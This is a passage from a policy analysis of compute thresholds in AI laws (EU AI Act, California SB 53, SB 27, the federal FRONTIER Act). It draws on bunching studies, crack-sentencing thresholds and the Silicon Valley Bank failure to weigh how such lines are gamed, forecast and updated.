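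The study therefore can't show that 0.08% is the right limit. A jump in penalties at 0.07% or 0.09% might well have had a similar effect on the drivers just above it. Evidence for a particular limit has to come from crash risk, which rises smoothly through 0.08%. Hansen would prefer penalties that rise more steeply with the alcohol level or, if that is politically impossible, more than two thresholds.

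Researchers disagree about why the penalties work. The largest fall in repeat offending came between three months and a year after the first test, when most 90-day suspensions had ended, so Hansen thinks drivers mainly learned to avoid further punishment. de Figueiredo (2016) used some 200,000 alcohol tests and concluded that penalties work mainly by keeping offenders off the road. Hansen can't rule out some effect of that kind. Hansen's study covers only people whom the police had already tested, so it leaves out people whom the limit stops from ever driving after drinking.

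### What this predicts for AI developers

An AI developer is more like a French employer than a driver, because it plans its training compute months ahead, counts the total itself and usually keeps the figure secret.

Suppose a company planned to train a model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly above the EU's threshold. If it cut the run to 9.9 × 10^24, it would use 10% less compute, and by the 2020 scaling law its model's loss would be only about 0.5% higher. The company might well accept that to avoid the heavier duties. A company that planned to use 10^26 FLOP would have to cut its compute by nine-tenths to get below the same threshold, and its model's loss would be about 12% higher. It would probably exceed the threshold and comply with the duties. We should therefore expect bunching among developers whose plans were close to the threshold, much as the gap among French firms ended at about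 59 employees.

The incentive to stay below a threshold also depends on the law's other provisions. In the EU, a developer gains less by staying below 10^25, because the Commission can still designate its model. California has no such power, but the added legal burden at 10^26 is small for many developers. A company with revenue below $500 million would face only the lighter duties, and a company that has already trained one model above 10^26 remains a frontier developer however small its next model is. A company with high revenue that has never trained a model above 10^26 has the strongest reason to stay below it. The proposed cap on research in SB 27 would add a much larger burden at $1 billion of research spending, and would probably cause a stronger response.

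It is unclear whether any developer has limited the size of a training run to stay below a legal threshold. McCandlish's disclosure about Anthropic's 2026 Claude models doesn't show that Anthropic did. Some of the models were considerably below 10^26 FLOP, and a company trying to avoid the law would be more likely to stop just under the threshold.

Outsiders couldn't easily settle the matter with a bunching study. Garicano and his co-authors had about 200,000 manufacturers to count, while Epoch AI had found only 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. Estimates of training compute can also be wrong by a factor of three, which would hide a cluster of models just below the threshold. Even accurate totals could miss some avoidance, because a developer can shift computing to activities that a law doesn't count.

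### When bunching is likely

Bunching is most likely when crossing the line brings a large jump in duties or penalties, when the regulated party controls the quantity, and when officials rarely check it. A large jump isn't enough by itself. Washington's drivers, for example, faced fines and jail but couldn't control their readings precisely enough to bunch. Control also matters little when crossing the line has only small consequences, which is why a tax kink gives people less reason to bunch than a notch.

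Weak checks make bunching easier, because people can change the reported figure without changing their conduct. A regulator who sees many declarations just below a threshold therefore can't tell whether the rule has made anyone more cautious. Compute thresholds meet two of the conditions for bunching, since developers control the quantity and officials have few independent figures to compare it with. The condition legislators can most easily change is the size of the jump, which they can reduce by phasing duties in.

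Moving a threshold doesn't remove the incentive to adjust behaviour around it. After Congress raised the threshold for crack cases from 50 to 280 grams in 2010, prosecutors who had previously had an unusually high share of cases just above 50 grams also tended to have more just above 280 grams.

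## Who changes the number, and how fast it goes out of date

A gram of crack cocaine is about as harmful now as it was in 2010, when Congress set a threshold of 280 grams, but a threshold for training compute goes out of date. Developers train larger models every year, so more models cross a fixed threshold. Developers also get more capability from the same compute, so a model below the threshold can do things that once required a model well above it.

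These changes call for opposite corrections. Suppose two regulators each set a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2023. One wanted to cover only models close to the largest. If the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, it would have raised the threshold to 6.4 × 10^26 by 2026. The other wanted to keep covering any model as capable as a 10^25 model of 2023. If the compute needed for that capability halved every eight months, it would have lowered the threshold to about 4.4 × 10^23 by 2026. The two thresholds would differ by a factor of more than a thousand, though each regulator had updated correctly for its purpose. Legislators who promise to keep a threshold up to date have to decide which purpose they mean.

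### How many models will cross the line

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number of models above several fixed thresholds. They start with the total computing used for AI, which they expect to grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year. They assume 40% of it trains released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern in Epoch AI's records of 296 notable models from 2017 to 2023. Models within a factor of ten of the year's largest get about 90% of the compute, and models in the next factor of ten down get about 9%. The largest model gets between 5% and 50% of the year's total. Kumar and Manning ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets.

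| Year | Total above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | Total above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

Epoch AI counted 33 models at or above 10^25 by June 2025, roughly on course for the first forecast. The current number is unclear. The forecast of 24 models above 10^26 by the end of 2026 may be too high, because most of this year's Claude models were below that threshold.

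Kumar and Manning also ran their model on the years 2020 to 2023, and its ranges included every actual count. But they had built the model with data from the same years, so this is limited evidence for it. Their totals also aren't a direct count of regulated models, because they include models that developers never offer in Europe and leave out obscure models and those that other companies have modified.

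Even the bottom of the range, 103 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, is about three times the 2025 count. An office that can examine 15 models a year would have to hire many more people, examine each model less closely, or exempt most models.

### A line that follows the largest model

The last column of the table hardly changes from year to year. Kumar and Manning therefore consider a relative threshold, which would cover any new model that used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest so far. Their assumptions explain why the count stays so steady. They imply roughly that:

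**new models within a factor of ten of the largest ≈ 2.3 ÷ the largest model's share of that year's training compute**

The 2.3 is the natural logarithm of ten. If the largest model uses 15% of the year's training compute, about 15 models can fit in that range. The formula doesn't include total compute, so when total compute grows, the models near the top get bigger but not more numerous.

In Kumar and Manning's version of such a threshold, a regulator could set the number at the start of each quarter, based on the largest model that existed then. Developers could follow it without knowing their rivals' totals, though the regulator would still need honest figures from the leading companies. The largest model on record can never get smaller, so the threshold could only rise, and a developer that planned to stay below it wouldn't find halfway through training that it had dropped.

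But a line that only rises stops covering abilities that may still be dangerous. Suppose the largest model used 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the line is a tenth of that, 5 × 10^25. If the largest model's compute grows fourfold each year, the line will be at 8 × 10^26 after two years. A company could then train a model as large as today's largest, using better methods, and have no duties. A single very large training run could also lift the line above every other company's models.

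Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the choice depends on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier. The frontier is a sensible place to look for dangers nobody has seen yet, but not for known ones, such as help with a biological weapon.

### Statutes, recommendations and delegated powers

A number that only a legislature can change is the easiest to plan around but the slowest to correct. In 1986 Congress set the threshold for a ten-year minimum sentence for crack at 50 grams, and it didn't change that number until 2010. The US Sentencing Commission, the federal body that writes sentencing guidelines, had urged Congress to narrow the sentencing gap between crack and powder cocaine in 1995, 1997, 2002 and 2007.

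California uses a similar procedure for AI. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* called for thresholds to be "flexible and readily updated", as quoted in BCLP's *From veto to victory*. SB 53's author gave up the attorney general's power to update the definitions, and a yearly report from the Department of Technology took its place, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The first report is due by 1 January 2027. Even if it recommended a new number and legislators passed an ordinary bill at once, the change would normally not take effect until January 2028. At the eight-month rate, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by almost two-thirds in that year.

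The yearly report gives developers early warning of a possible change. It also gives some indication of the change's direction, because the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page reproduces a duty to match any federal definition that is consistent with the act's purposes.

The European Commission can act faster. The AI Act lets it change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a measure the Commission adopts under powers given to it by the legislature. The European Parliament and the Council of member states then have three months to object, or six if either asks for more time. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware among the reasons for a change, so the Commission could move the number in either direction. A developer therefore gets some months of warning but can't rely on 10^25 when it plans a model for 2028. The Commission might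 not use this power, though, and the figure was still 10^25 in July 2026, two years after the Act came into force.

An agency can make its changes easier to plan for by announcing them in advance. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would delay any change for at least 180 days after the agency published it. A main training run usually takes two to six months, so most developers could finish a run they had already begun.

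Automatic adjustment changes a threshold without a new vote or an official's discretion. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have adjusted its dollar limits for inflation every year, to the nearest $100 (ETO AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*). Developers could have predicted these changes fairly well because inflation is usually low and the government publishes it, but nobody publishes an agreed index of how much compute a dangerous ability requires. Legislators could instead write a schedule into the law, such as halving the compute threshold every year. The schedule would be perfectly predictable, but wrong if efficiency improved faster or slower than they had guessed. SB 1047 left later changes to its compute thresholds to a state agency.

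### The bank that grew to $209 billion

American bank regulation shows what can go wrong when legislators move a threshold. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed stricter supervision on banks with at least $50 billion in assets, including stress tests that estimate a bank's losses in a severe recession. Regional banks argued that the threshold was too low, because their failure wouldn't endanger the financial system. Even Barney Frank, one of the law's two main sponsors, came to think the threshold should be higher.

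In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion. Adjusting for inflation since 2010 would have raised it only to about $58 billion, so Congress was making a new judgement about which banks were dangerous. Congress also let the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, apply stricter rules to banks with assets between $100 billion and $250 billion. In 2019 the Federal Reserve relaxed many of its rules for banks of that size.

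Silicon Valley Bank had $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 and $211 billion two years later. It put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. The bank ended that year with $209 billion in assets, below the new threshold and more than four times the old one. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. The government then protected even the uninsured depositors because it judged that the failure threatened the banking system.

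Senator Elizabeth Warren and others who wanted to restore the lower threshold blamed the 2018 law. The Federal Reserve's review, published that April, partly supported them, estimating that under the earlier rules the bank would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022. The bank had passed $100 billion in assets in 2021, but the relaxed rules allowed such a long transition that its first official stress test wasn't due until 2024.

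Defenders of the 2018 law replied that supervisors had already found serious problems at the bank but acted slowly. The stress tests used then also focused on a recession with falling interest rates, so the bank might well have passed them. The review put much of the blame on the bank's managers and on its supervisors. The higher threshold probably didn't cause the failure, but it removed some requirements that could have exposed the problem sooner.

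The European Commission's power to designate AI models is similar to the Federal Reserve's power over mid-sized banks, and it would help just as little if officials didn't use it. Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size in two years, while the tests for larger banks took three years to reach it, and AI developers can grow faster than the bank did.

### The dispute over 10^25

In October 2026 Anthropic gave members of Congress a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Anthropic wants a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, a tenth of the number in the state laws. The company soon promised to revise the draft, but that was because safety advocates thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*,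 2026).

David Sacks, who advised the Trump administration on AI, objected to the compute threshold. 24/7 Wall St. reported that he thought some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he added that small firms would find compliance costs harder to bear than large firms would. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models.

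That gap makes 10^25 look further from the frontier than it is. According to McCandlish, some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier this year used less than 10^26, which is less than ten times the threshold.

Sacks expects training to get cheaper, so that ordinary start-ups will pass 10^25. Supporters of the lower line, such as McCandlish, expect better algorithms to put powerful models below a higher one. Both are probably right. Clark's estimate for 10^25 FLOP was $10 million in 2024. If the computing a dollar buys keeps doubling every two years, that will fall to about $1.25 million in 2030. If the compute needed for a given ability also keeps halving every eight months, then between 2026 and 2030:

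**10^25 × 2^(48 ÷ 8) = 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP**

In 2030, then, a start-up could spend $1.25 million on a model as capable as one that takes 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP today, which is more than six times the American threshold. Sacks would be right that the law had reached small companies, but those companies would also have models that legislators now consider worth watching, as supporters of the lower threshold argue. The two sides disagree about whether such a model will still be dangerous in 2030, when defences may have improved and the best models will be far more capable.

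A size limit addresses much of Sacks's objection. A start-up that spends a few million dollars on training would be far below SB 53's $500 million revenue limit or SB 27's research-spending limit. But fixed dollar limits also catch more companies over time. A company with $20 million in revenue that triples it every year will pass $500 million in three years. By then it can afford a safety team, so this is less of a problem than a compute threshold that gets cheaper to reach.

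The objection also depends on what the law requires of companies below the size limit. Under SB 53, a smaller frontier developer's transparency report needs little more than contact details, a release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A start-up could write that in an afternoon. But a company that had spent $1.25 million on training would struggle to afford yearly audits or tests that cost $5 million. Exempting small companies from such requirements, however, would leave some very capable models almost unregulated.

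Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since Sacks invests in start-ups and Anthropic competes with them. But a low compute threshold with a high company-size limit would burden Anthropic more than its small rivals, so the proposal is harder to dismiss as an attempt to keep competitors out.

### Bills that would move the line

California is moving towards lower thresholds. The report that the Governor released in November recommends baseline standards for all AI companies. Taken literally, that would remove the compute threshold for those standards. AB 1 is less sweeping. Mowshowitz reports that it would strengthen SB 53 and lower its threshold from 10^26 to 10^25. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill on 7 December, weeks before the Department of Technology's first recommendation was due.

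SB 27 also uses 10^25. It would let the state's emergency services office adjust the cap on research computing every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). That would keep the cap more current than any of the other procedures, but a company planning a year of research would know its allowance for only the first three months.

The federal proposals keep the higher number. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft, uses 10^26 and covers only frontier developers above a minimum revenue. The smallest companies would then escape even the lighter duties that SB 53 imposes on them.

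The FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors developed as part of the same project, also starts at 10^26. Its heavier duties begin when a company has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue. The strictest duties begin at $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue. Measuring spending over three years makes it harder for a company to drop out of a tier by cutting its spending for a year.

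The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to consider factors including advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are the main reason to lower a compute threshold. A developer below the thresholds could be sure that the law would not apply to it, but Congress would have to pass another act to cover a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

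The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes first, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. It would bar states from imposing their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the Act's targets. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25 and Congress then passed the bill, the threshold for those duties would return to 10^26, and the Under Secretary could only raise it.
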